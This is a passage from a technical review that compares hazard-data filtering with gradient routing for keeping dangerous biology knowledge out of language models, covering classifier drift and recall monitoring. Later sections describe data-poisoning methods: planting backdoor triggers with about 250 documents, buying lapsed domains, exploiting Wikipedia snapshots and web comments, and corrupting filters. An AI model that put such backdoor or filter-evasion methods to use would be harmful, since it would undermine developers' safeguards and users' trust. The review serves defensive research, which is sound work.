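Roland and colleagues think absorption probably explains GRAM's result with half the labels missing, but they say nobody has yet confirmed this directly. Their labels were missing at random, as in Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, and features learned from labeled text may help less with those. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies labels that systematically miss certain kinds of cases, using models with eight billion parameters. However, it adds small trainable parts to an already trained model and targets unwanted behavior, so it is only indirect evidence about knowledge learned in pretraining.

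### Marking hazardous text and keeping the knowledge

Token inoculation uses labels to control when a model reveals hazardous knowledge, but leaves that knowledge in the weights. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) start with a finished chat model and continue its pretraining on biology papers and Wikipedia text, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence in the papers. They then fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker just before each correct answer. For 500 of those questions, they also train it to refuse when the marker is absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker to ordinary users, so the model normally refuses.

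Labeling took little effort because software did it. The software scored each sentence by whether its wording was closer to keywords about manipulating organisms or to keywords about clinical care, and marked the 40.5% of sentences that scored above a threshold. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. Its average on biology, virology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. But when the questions had no answer options, the model refused 30% of the harmless virology questions as well as 88% of the hazardous ones.

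Lee, Han and Yun argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers it must withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones better (rank correlation 0.54).

They also varied the threshold for marking sentences, which gives some idea of how much the marks matter. Their main score combines the drop in hazardous answers with the share of virology performance the model keeps, and a perfect score is 1. The score was 0.83 with 40.5% of sentences marked and 0.70 with none marked, so the fine-tuning accounted for much of the score. Marking fewer sentences left more hazardous answers, and marking more made the model worse at harmless virology. But moving the threshold changes which kinds of sentences get marked, so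 these results don't show what would happen if a classifier missed half of the hazardous sentences at random, or every hazardous sentence in an unfamiliar format.

Failing to mark some hazardous text may do less harm with this method than with gradient routing, because the method doesn't depend on keeping knowledge out of particular weights, but all the hazardous knowledge stays in the model. In Lee, Han and Yun's tests, typing the marker into a question didn't help users get that knowledge, and the model refused slightly more often. However, someone with a copy of the weights could put the marker just before the answer, where it appeared in the training data, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Lee, Han and Yun therefore propose the method only for models whose weights stay with the developer. With gradient routing, the developer can delete the set-aside weights before publishing the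 model, so an attacker would have to retrain whatever knowledge the deletion removed.

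## When does sparse labeling do better than full filtering?

Gradient routing does better than deletion when much of the hazardous text is unlabeled and the missing labels are scattered at random. When nearly all of that text is labeled, deletion removes about as much knowledge as routing, and it is simpler and costs less for a single model. Routing showed its clearest advantage in tests on small models where the filter could delete only labeled text. A real developer would first train a classifier on the labeled text and use it to find more hazardous text.

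### Giving both methods the same labels

In Roland and colleagues' half-labeled test, the training data contained about 8 billion tokens of ordinary text and roughly 80 million on the four restricted subjects. The filter deleted the restricted text that still had labels and treated the unlabeled restricted text as ordinary, while GRAM, the modular form of gradient routing, trained on all the data.

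On the restricted subjects, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60 and the filter's was 0.85, each consistent to within about 0.01 across three training runs. The filter did badly because a model learns most from its first examples of a subject and picks up general language elsewhere, so halving the text on virology reduces its progress by much less than half. But GRAM did slightly worse than the filter on ordinary text, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.99.

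That small difference may not mean much. A filter with perfect labels scored only 0.92 on ordinary text. Roland and colleagues attribute this to restricted papers helping the model with other subjects. But restricted papers made up only 1% of the text, and filtered models averaged 0.99 in a larger experiment with full labels.

In that larger experiment, with 800 million parameters and a label on every document, GRAM came close to matching filtering on ordinary text, on the subjects it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to remove. It was also about as resistant to relearning the removed topics through fine-tuning. On the children's stories, fine-tuning raised the compute ratio on those topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. For an unlearning method applied after training, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so that method had hidden the knowledge more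 than removed it.

Cloud and colleagues found the same reversal in their 28-million-parameter model. When every forest story had a label, the filtered model best resisted retraining on 64 forest stories. When labels were missing, routing did better both before and after retraining. Routing more text did more damage to the model's performance on other stories, so the damage was greatest when labels were plentiful and filtering already worked well.

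These comparisons understate how well filtering can work because they don't let the filter generalize. Someone with labels for half of a corpus could train a classifier on them, and it would probably find most of the remaining virology papers, which look little like web pages or computer code. We can more usefully treat the unlabeled half as text that a classifier has already missed. A 50% miss rate is then probably too pessimistic for an easily recognized subject, but it is too optimistic to assume that a real classifier misses documents at random.

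### Removing Spanish with some labels missing

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and varied the share of Spanish stories left unlabeled. As that share rose from zero, the model's Spanish improved quickly with filtering, but much more slowly with selective gradient masking, their version of gradient routing. When 1% of the Spanish stories were unlabeled, the routed model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter.

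The routed model was slightly worse at English, though. By the end of training, its loss on English stories was about where the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through, although both models trained on the same English stories. It also used roughly two and a half times as much training compute, because Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens and the filter removed nearly all of it. Most of that extra compute would disappear with real hazardous text, which is a far smaller share of a corpus.

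In another set of runs, the researchers varied the simulated classifier's false positives as well as its misses. Routing removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings with imperfect recall, and its lead was especially large when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish. The penalty on English shrank as the classifier became less accurate. Lowering a filter's threshold brings it closer to full recall, where routing loses its advantage, but also discards more harmless text.

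### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment used a real classifier's labels and did not hide any of them. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own software to assign each article one subject. Articles labeled biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on other subjects can also contain biology, which a single label for the whole article misses.

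They compared routing with a weak filter, which deleted only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of their training on the subjects that remained. The table converts the reported results into compute ratios.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
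|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Routing is clearly better than the strict filter for removing biology while keeping the neighboring subjects, since it removed more biology and preserved nearly twice as much progress in medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The choice between routing and the weak filter is harder, because routing had a lower biology ratio (0.01 versus 0.05) but also a lower ratio on neighboring subjects (0.62 versus 0.93). A developer of a medical assistant might reasonably prefer the weak filter.

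Shilov and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, which uses each model's losses throughout training. At any given loss on the neighboring subjects, the routed model had the highest loss on biology. That is good evidence of selective removal, but a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between finished models like those in the table. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead of biology.

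The fine-tuning results were closer. The team fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's loss on biology.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

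The routed model might have been slow to relearn biology because it was slightly worse overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general knowledge was about as poor as the routed model's. In this comparison, the routed model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deleting the set-aside weights had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. On this evidence, routing is about as durable as filtering.

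### How much recall would a filter need?

Leakage is one way to compare routing with a more accurate filter. It is the amount of hazardous text an ordinary model would have to train on to learn as much as the routed model did, divided by the amount of unlabeled hazardous text. A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because every hazardous token it misses goes into training as ordinary text.

To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve relating the amount of Spanish to the loss on Spanish. They then looked up the point on the curve where an ordinary model matched the routed one. For the run with 144 million unlabeled tokens, a fifth of the Spanish, that point was 965,000 tokens:

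leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million hazardous tokens and a developer labels 80% of them. If leakage were the same, the 20 million unlabeled tokens would teach the routed model as much as 20,000,000 × 0.0067, or about 134,000 ordinary tokens. A filter would have to miss no more than 134,000 of the 100 million to do as well, which means a recall of about 99.87%. In general, if the developer labels a share c of the hazardous text and the leakage is λ, the filter needs a recall of

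r = 1 − λ(1 − c)

The answer depends heavily on λ. The next table keeps the same corpus and the same 80% labeling.

| Leakage | Equivalent ordinary tokens | Recall a filter needs to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | 134,000 | 99.87% |
| 0.02 | 400,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 2 million | 98% |
| 0.5 | 10 million | 90% |
| 1 | 20 million | 80% |

The first two rows are within the range measured for the 64-million-parameter model, whose leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. No filter is known to reach the recall in those rows on real hazardous text, and proving that one had would require an enormous audit. But if leakage rose to 0.1, a filter with 98% recall would do as well. O'Brien and colleagues reported that recall for their keyword list, although on a test that made misses unlikely.

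Even 134,000 tokens is about as much text as a long book. The figure is also an average over a whole subject, so a developer can't tell from it whether the model learned a little about everything in the unlabeled text or memorized one dangerous procedure.

### Why the example is not a forecast

The leakage figure comes from a model far smaller than the models of concern, and from Spanish, which is unusually easy to isolate. Spanish has its own vocabulary and grammar, so the set-aside weights could specialize in it without taking over much that English needs, whereas hazardous virology uses the same words and ideas as harmless virology. Spanish also supplied hundreds of millions of labeled tokens, while a real weapons topic might supply too few for the set-aside weights to specialize at all. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that even biology's 3.7% share of Wikipedia is probably larger than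 a real hazard's share of a corpus.

The Spanish labels were also missing at random. If a classifier instead missed every protocol written in a rare format, leakage could be much higher.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which Shilov and colleagues find encouraging. But that is only an eightfold range. The larger models also trained on more text, and their set-aside units made up a smaller share of the network because the number of those units stayed fixed. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of size. The researchers measured loss, and the models were too small to test whether they had lost a dangerous capability.

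Roland and colleagues found that, with full labels, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But they hid labels only at 400 million parameters, so the 5-billion-parameter result doesn't show that routing works with missing labels at that size. They also don't know whether the separation between modules would survive post-training, which every commercial chat model goes through.

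### The compute penalty

Routing can require more training compute to reach the same general ability. For the Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues put this penalty at 5% in their main results, 6% in their introduction, and both in their appendix. The appendix at one point describes the penalty as the compute used by the masking operations. But they calculated it from the final loss, so it measures slower learning and does not include any extra time the masking takes on real hardware.

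The choice of comparison matters more than the difference between 5% and 6%, since both figures compare routing with an ordinary model trained on everything. A developer choosing between routing and filtering should compare routing with the filtered model, which had a compute ratio of 1.10 on general knowledge with the weak filter. Since 0.95 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.86, routing effectively lost 14% of the compute compared with weak filtering. This estimate is rough because a 10% gain looks too large for a filter that freed only 3.7% of the training text for other subjects, and the conversion from loss to compute may be off by several percentage points.

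The details of the method make a much larger difference. When the team applied Cloud and colleagues' original form of gradient routing to Wikipedia, the model's final losses were roughly those the weakly filtered model had reached after 20% of its training. Choosing the wrong variant could therefore waste most of a training run.

Even a 5% penalty would come to $5 million on a training run that used $100 million of compute. At the illustrative rate of $100 an hour used earlier, that would buy 50,000 hours of specialist time, enough for four audits of 150,000 documents each. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' whole filtering pipeline took only 0.83% of their training compute.

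Saving money on labels is therefore a weak reason to use routing for a large model. A better reason is that routing might limit what the model learns from hazardous text that goes unlabeled even after heavy spending on labels, provided that text resembles the labeled text.

### When a developer needs several versions

GRAM uses less compute than filtering when a developer wants to give different users different models. Roland and colleagues consider five versions, one with none of the restricted subjects and four with one subject each. Filtering requires a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produces all five in a single run and so uses a fifth of the compute. Because the developer can combine modules freely, the saving grows with each extra version that users need.

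The developer also has fewer weights to store and serve. Five filtered models take up five times as much memory as one, and some may go unused much of the time. At 800 million parameters, GRAM's four modules together added about 197 million parameters, or roughly a quarter, and switching on one module added about 6%. The researchers shortened GRAM's training slightly to offset the modules' extra computation, so the fivefold saving already accounts for it.

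GRAM might also work for longer lists of topics. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their total share of the training text the same. Performance on ordinary stories stayed roughly constant. The compute ratio on removed topics rose modestly but stayed between about 0.65 and 0.74.

However, training five models from scratch takes more compute than any other way to use a filter. A developer can instead train one model on filtered text, copy it, and then train each copy on one restricted subject. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the compute further by leaving the filtered model unchanged and training a small set of extra weights for each subject. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, LoRA matched filtering about as well as GRAM did and used no more training compute.

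With full labels, then, the fivefold saving is not a reason to choose GRAM over LoRA. GRAM did better when users needed several subjects at once. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules on, while LoRA got worse on every subject when all its add-ons ran together. LoRA also did no better than filtering when labels were missing. Its compute ratio in the half-labeled test was 0.85, the same as for filtering, because its starting model had already learned from the unlabeled papers.

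The comparison may overstate how well LoRA works, because each restricted subject had only about 40 million tokens and LoRA's small add-ons might not have room for a subject with far more text. Roland and colleagues therefore expect that the methods' results could diverge with more restricted data or repeated passes over it.

### Choosing what to remove after training

Another approach lets developers decide after training which documents are hazardous. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles so that they could later remove any one article's influence. Each MLP layer had 500 shared units, which ran on every article, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determined which 100 units from the pool also ran on it.

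Every article updates the shared units, so other articles keep interfering with a fact that appears in only one. That article's own 100 units face much less interference and learn the fact first, which leaves the shared units little to learn from it. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared units instead.

When the researchers switched off an article's units, the model mostly lost the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in others. Its results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. The method did not reduce general ability on standard tests, so a compute penalty like the one for the Wikipedia biology model may be avoidable.

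This could help when a classifier misses a hazardous document, because an auditor who found it after training could still remove what the model had learned only from that document. The developer would need to know each document's source, but not whether it was hazardous. However, if several websites had copied a dangerous protocol, the model would store it as shared knowledge and retain it after the removal. To remove it, the developer would have to group all the copies as one source before training, which brings back the labeling problem.

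Ghosal and colleagues used the Harry Potter books to test a grouped source. Retraining undid an ordinary unlearning method in fewer than ten steps, but it did not undo the removal. Unlike hazardous biology, however, these books are easy to identify.

### The case for filtering

Filtering is much easier to implement than gradient routing, which changes how every batch updates the network. A filter runs before training, so several models can use its results, and it requires no changes to the training software. Roland and colleagues warn that building GRAM into a commercial training system would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Auditors can also inspect a filter's output before the expensive training run begins, whereas a routing failure may only show up after the model has trained.

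Filtering also keeps flagged text out of training, so a filtered model has only the hazardous knowledge it learned from missed documents and related harmless text. With routing, the weights contain the hazardous knowledge until the developer deletes part of them, and anyone who stole a copy before then would have the full model.

The evidence for filtering also comes from larger models. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on questions about hazardous biology, and those models were 17 times the size of the one in Roland and colleagues' half-labeled test, which measured only loss. Rathi and Radford say that gradient routing promises robustness to imperfect labels "in principle", which fairly describes the evidence so far.

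Filtering is the better choice for a developer releasing one model if the hazardous subject is easy to recognize and audits find few misses. It is also safer when the hazard is so rare that there would be little data to train the set-aside weights, or when creating any model with the hazardous knowledge is an unacceptable risk. If the developer later needs a few versions for trusted users, training the filtered model on the restricted subjects will often be enough.

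Routing becomes more attractive when audits keep finding hazardous documents that the filter missed and that resemble the labeled text, and when lowering the filter's threshold would delete too much useful science. It also suits a developer who wants to offer many combinations of subjects and can protect the full model. That developer can still run a classifier over the whole corpus, route the text it confidently flags, and leave uncertain documents unlabeled.

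A developer could also delete the most dangerous documents and route the rest, but this might weaken the routing. The set-aside weights need labeled hazardous text to specialize, and the deleted documents may be the ones needed to train them to absorb the most dangerous material that labeling misses. Less dangerous papers on the same subject might work as substitutes. Developers could test this by training small models with all documents of one kind, such as laboratory protocols, left unlabeled, and measuring how much of that material the models still learn.

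## What if the data change, or someone plants text to defeat the labels?

A classifier that catches 98% of hazardous text one year may catch much less the next, because people start writing about new subjects in new words. People can also plant text on the web to influence models trained on it. About 250 planted documents can give language models of very different sizes a simple hidden behavior, but that number is a poor guide to how many missed documents would teach a model hazardous science.

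### How ordinary change lowers recall

A developer usually sets the threshold using the documents available at the time. Recall then depends on how far above the threshold hazardous documents tend to score. If their scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is t, then

recall = Φ((μ − t) ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A threshold 2.05 standard deviations below the mean gives a recall of 98%. Suppose newer hazardous documents score 0.77 standard deviations lower on average, because they contain fewer of the words the classifier learned from. The threshold is now only 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, and recall is 90%. The same shift would take a classifier with 85% recall down to 60%.

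Many kinds of change could lower scores in this way. Virologists named SARS-CoV-2 in February 2020, so no keyword list from 2019 could have included it. A list of English terms would miss most protocols written in Chinese. A program that designs genetic sequences may contain few biological words, and a text classifier can't read a diagram, which matters if the model also trains on images. New science can also make the policy out of date, and then the old labels are wrong too.

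Language models add to the problem by restating old information in new words. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted claims survive when software rewrites web pages as new training text, and about two thirds did. A hazardous fact could survive in the same way, in wording absent from the classifier's training data.

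Most measurements of how classifiers perform as data change over time come from social media. *HALTT* (2026), a project on how hateful language has changed over a century, cites studies that consistently found that hate-speech classifiers performed much worse on text from a period far from that of their training data. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) lists similar declines for classifiers of topic, sentiment, stance and political ideology. According to *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023), changes over time in rumor-detection data mainly affect the text of the rumors, because new topics appear.

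The decline can be gradual or sudden. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) describes some classifiers that got steadily worse over months and others, trained to judge sentiment about vaccines, whose performance fell by about 20% in early 2020 as COVID-19 spread. Even a short time gap can lower performance. *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (2021) reports that changing only the period the training tweets came from lowered F1 by 4.1 to 6.5 points on three datasets.

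These figures show that a test score describes a classifier's performance on text from a particular time. They don't show how quickly a biology filter would get worse. Scientific vocabulary probably changes more slowly than slang, and a drop in F1 may come from lower precision instead of lower recall.

There is less evidence about other languages. *No Time Like the Present* notes that German datasets for detecting abusive language are relatively rare and tend to yield worse F1 scores. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists filtering across languages and media as an unsolved problem. A developer can avoid part of this problem by training only on English. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested does this by discarding pages unlikely to be in English. But a model trained this way would be much less useful to people who speak other languages.

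### How to notice a falling recall

Suppose a corpus contains one billion documents, of which one million are hazardous. The classifier's recall falls from 98% to 90%, and it still wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents.

| | Recall of 98% | Recall of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents missed | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Hazardous documents per million cleared | 20 | 102 |
| Documents flagged | 20,960,000 | 20,880,000 |
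| Documents classified correctly | 98.000% | 97.992% |

The classifier now misses five times as many hazardous documents, but the number it flags falls by only 0.4%, and its overall accuracy hardly changes. A developer who tracked only the number flagged and the overall accuracy would probably not notice the additional misses.

Testing the classifier on new hazardous documents reveals a drop in recall much more clearly than reading cleared text at random. If specialists collect 100 such documents and run the classifier on them, they should expect about two misses if recall is still 98%, and ten if it has fallen to 90%. If they treat six or more misses as an alarm, they will catch the fall about 94% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1.5% of the time. To see a similar difference by reading cleared text at random, they would need about 150,000 documents, which would contain about three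 misses at the old recall and 15 at the new one.

The specialists must find these 100 documents without help from the classifier, for instance by following new journals. If they drew the documents from text the classifier had flagged, the sample would contain no misses and measured recall would always be 100%. They should also include other languages and formats, because testing on 100 English papers would not measure recall on Russian ones.

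Developers can check the distribution of scores more often, because this takes no new labels. If the average score of Portuguese pages suddenly drops, for example, the software that extracts their text may have changed. But hazardous documents are so rare that a shift in their scores alone would barely change the overall distribution. Comparing scores within each language, source and document type helps, though the shift may still be hard to see.

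Developers should also measure recall separately on new text. Suppose a tenth of the hazardous documents are new, and the classifier catches half of those and 98% of the older ones. Overall recall is still 93.2%, so developers who check only that figure would miss the classifier's poor performance on new text. If a dangerous method was published last year, it may appear only in the new text.

When recall has fallen, the developer can label a new sample and retrain the classifier. A random sample of 10,000 documents would contain only about ten hazardous ones, so the developer needs to add examples from specialists or from high-scoring text. The large model that supplies the labels may also be out of date if its training ended before the new methods appeared. After retraining, the developer has to choose a new threshold. All this is best done before pretraining begins, because *Open Technical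 Problems* warns that bad filtering may only become apparent at the end of a long training run.

### Who can alter the training data

Data poisoning means planting text or images in a training corpus to change what a model learns. Attackers may want to plant a behavior in the model, slip hazardous knowledge past a filter, corrupt the classifier's training labels, or get useful text removed.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could cheaply alter the data that models train on. Many image datasets store only web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain can change what later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. The paper also describes a weakness in how Wikipedia makes the copies that developers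 train on. Moderators usually revert malicious edits within minutes, but a copy made before then keeps the edit permanently.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used lapsed domains to attack two of the datasets and found none. But they found that ordinary changes had altered about 175 million of the roughly 400 million images in one collection within about five months. So even without an attacker, a label may describe an older version of a page than the one a developer downloads.

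Graf and colleagues studied a more widespread opening, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would reach a training corpus by multiplying the shares that passed three stages:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of pages had comments. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Planted comments would therefore survive from about 0.13% of pages. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus whose filters the team used. The estimate may be too high, because the team simulated the comments and some real sites would have blocked them.

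### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how much planted text an attacker needs to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase, called a trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce nonsense after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

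The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training data contained more than 20 times as much text as the smallest's. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for every combination, for 72 models in total.

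The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of an earlier version of Dolma.

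The researchers saw the same pattern when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of planted text ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior.

Souly and colleagues did not test more complex behaviors, or whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later planted a more complex behavior that survived clean post-training and grew stronger with model size. The behavior was still detectable when planted text made up about 500,000 of 100 billion tokens (0.0005%).

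A better hazard filter would do little against such attacks, because nonsense after a trigger contains no virology for a biology classifier to flag. Ordinary tests of the finished model can also miss the backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

### Why planted triggers are a poor guide to missed documents

Shilov and colleagues draw a broader lesson from the Souly experiment. They write that the number of "malicious or mislabeled samples" needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, which implies that larger models need more accurate classifiers. If a corpus contains H hazardous documents and a model can safely train on at most K of them, the classifier needs a recall of at least

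1 − K ÷ H

If K is 250 and the corpus has a million hazardous documents, the required recall is 99.975%. A corpus ten times larger would have about ten million hazardous documents and require 99.9975% recall.

The arithmetic is correct, but the experiment doesn't supply a value of K for hazardous knowledge. All 250 planted documents taught the same association between one phrase and one response. If a filter misses 250 virology papers, they may cover 250 different subjects. The response was also nonsense, which takes no knowledge or skill to produce, whereas a laboratory procedure has many steps that the model must learn correctly and in order.

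Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, show why this difference matters. They gave small image classifiers several kinds of bad training data, including images with random wrong labels and images with a trigger that always led to the same wrong label. If a developer finds and deletes only some of the bad images and then retrains, a few remaining trigger images are enough for the classifier to relearn to give that wrong label to every image with the trigger, while a few remaining random errors affect only the mislabeled images themselves.

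Hazardous documents probably fall between these extremes. They share vocabulary and background knowledge, so a model could learn general virology from almost any large group of missed papers. But a specific measurement or technique is more like a random error, because the model can usually learn it only from documents that state or imply it. Missing 250 copies of one protocol may therefore affect the model very differently from missing 250 unrelated papers.

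Other experiments also cast doubt on a constant K. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity follows

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share of the training tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In their experiments, as in Gu and colleagues' tests with invented biographies, what mattered was the share of the training text. In Souly's, it was the number of documents.

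Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. Graf and colleagues planted text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models preferred the promoted company when planted text made up 0.1% of training tokens.

| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
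|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The planted preference faded more in larger models, whereas Hu's planted behavior grew stronger with size. When Graf's team planted only 0.001% of the training text, the effect after pretraining grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. But the largest model also trained on 20 times as much text, including about 520,000 planted tokens compared with 26,000 for the smallest. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from model size and how much from the additional planted text.

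Shilov and colleagues may still be right that larger models need more accurate classifiers. Gu's finding that larger models can learn rarer facts is better evidence for this. Souly's result shows that a tiny share of a corpus can matter, but the number of hazardous documents a filter misses, whether 200 or 2,000, does not by itself show whether the filter is good enough.

### Attacks on the filter itself

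An attacker who wants to get hazardous knowledge past a filter needs text that teaches the knowledge but scores below the threshold. Classifiers that give a whole document one score are the most vulnerable, because an attacker can hide a short passage in a long harmless page. The planted comments in Graf's test averaged only 37.5 words, which is enough to state a fact but hardly enough for a full procedure. The filters let through 5.5% of pages with these comments and 7.2% of pages with natural ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

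The motive for planting hazardous text is also unclear. A person who already has the text can use it directly, put it in a prompt, or fine-tune an open-weight model on it. All of these are faster than planting it and waiting for a developer to train another model. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants a popular closed model to give dangerous help to other people.

Corrupting the classifier may take less planted text, because a classifier learns from a much smaller collection than the model it protects. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter chat model on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack needed about as many planted examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000. They didn't test a document classifier, but O'Brien and colleagues trained their hazard classifier on a collection of similar size, drawn partly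 from the web. An attacker who planted pages there would still have had to fool the language model that labeled them.

A classifier can also inherit a fault from the model it is built on. Carlini and colleagues altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset, and trained an image model on the dataset. A safety filter built on that model then classified a particular image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker might alter text in the same way to get useful pages removed, such as those about a vaccine or a competitor's research.

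Keyword filters make it even easier to get a harmless article removed. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter deletes any document with two listed terms, so users' comments could in principle get the whole page deleted. A second classifier that reviews each flagged page might keep the article, and a filter that removes individual tokens would remove only the comment.

### Provenance, deduplication and a second classifier

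Provenance checks establish where a text came from and whether it has changed. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Carlini and colleagues recommend storing a hash with each labeled item so that users can confirm they have downloaded the labeled version. Six of the ten datasets they studied now include hashes. However, the check also fails after harmless changes, such as resizing an image, and it doesn't protect against a page that was already malicious when the developer first collected it.

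For sites such as Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying pages in a random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to revert bad edits. Waiting won't help with an abandoned blog with no moderators. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments or filtering them separately, treating pages as riskier if they accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of the same page over time to find text that users have added. These checks would also discard some useful material, since comment sections can contain good technical discussions. Graf and colleagues expect attacks to be easier in languages with little text online, where the same amount of planted text makes up a larger share.

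Deduplication, which removes repeated text, made no difference in Graf's test when applied to whole documents, even though the attack depends on repetition. This is probably because the same comment on two different pages leaves two different documents. Comparing passages instead would catch exact copies but could miss paraphrases. Deduplication may be more useful against hazardous text that the labels miss by accident, because it reduces how often a model reads a protocol that many websites have copied.

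A second classifier helps if it catches what the first one misses. The combined miss rate is

m₁ × c

where m₁ is the share of hazardous documents that the first classifier misses, and c is the share of those that the second misses too. If each classifier has 98% recall and their errors are unrelated, the combined miss rate is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which leaves 400 hazardous documents out of a million. If the second catches only half of the first one's misses, 10,000 remain. Two classifiers that learned from the same labels will probably share many blind spots, and an attacker will look for text that defeats both. Deleting everything that either one flags would also nearly double the number of harmless documents lost, from about 20 million to 40 million in the billion-document corpus, if their false positives are unrelated.

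Software that looks for planted examples directly doesn't yet solve the problem for pretraining. *GradSentry* (2026) examines the gradient that each fine-tuning example produces, and it found every planted example when these made up between 1% and 90% of the data. When they made up 5% or less, its average F1 was 82%, which implies that about 30% of the examples it flagged were harmless. The planted share of the training data for Souly's largest model was more than 6,000 times smaller than 1%. If that model's training documents were as long as the planted ones, there were about 155 million of them, and a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless documents would flag about 155,000 of them alongside the 250 planted ones.

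### Does absorption work against an attacker?

Gradient routing relies on absorption to handle unlabeled text, but both Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues tested this only with labels missing at random. Neither group tested it against someone trying to defeat the method. Roland and colleagues call for research on adversarial users, but those users act after training, too late to poison the training data.

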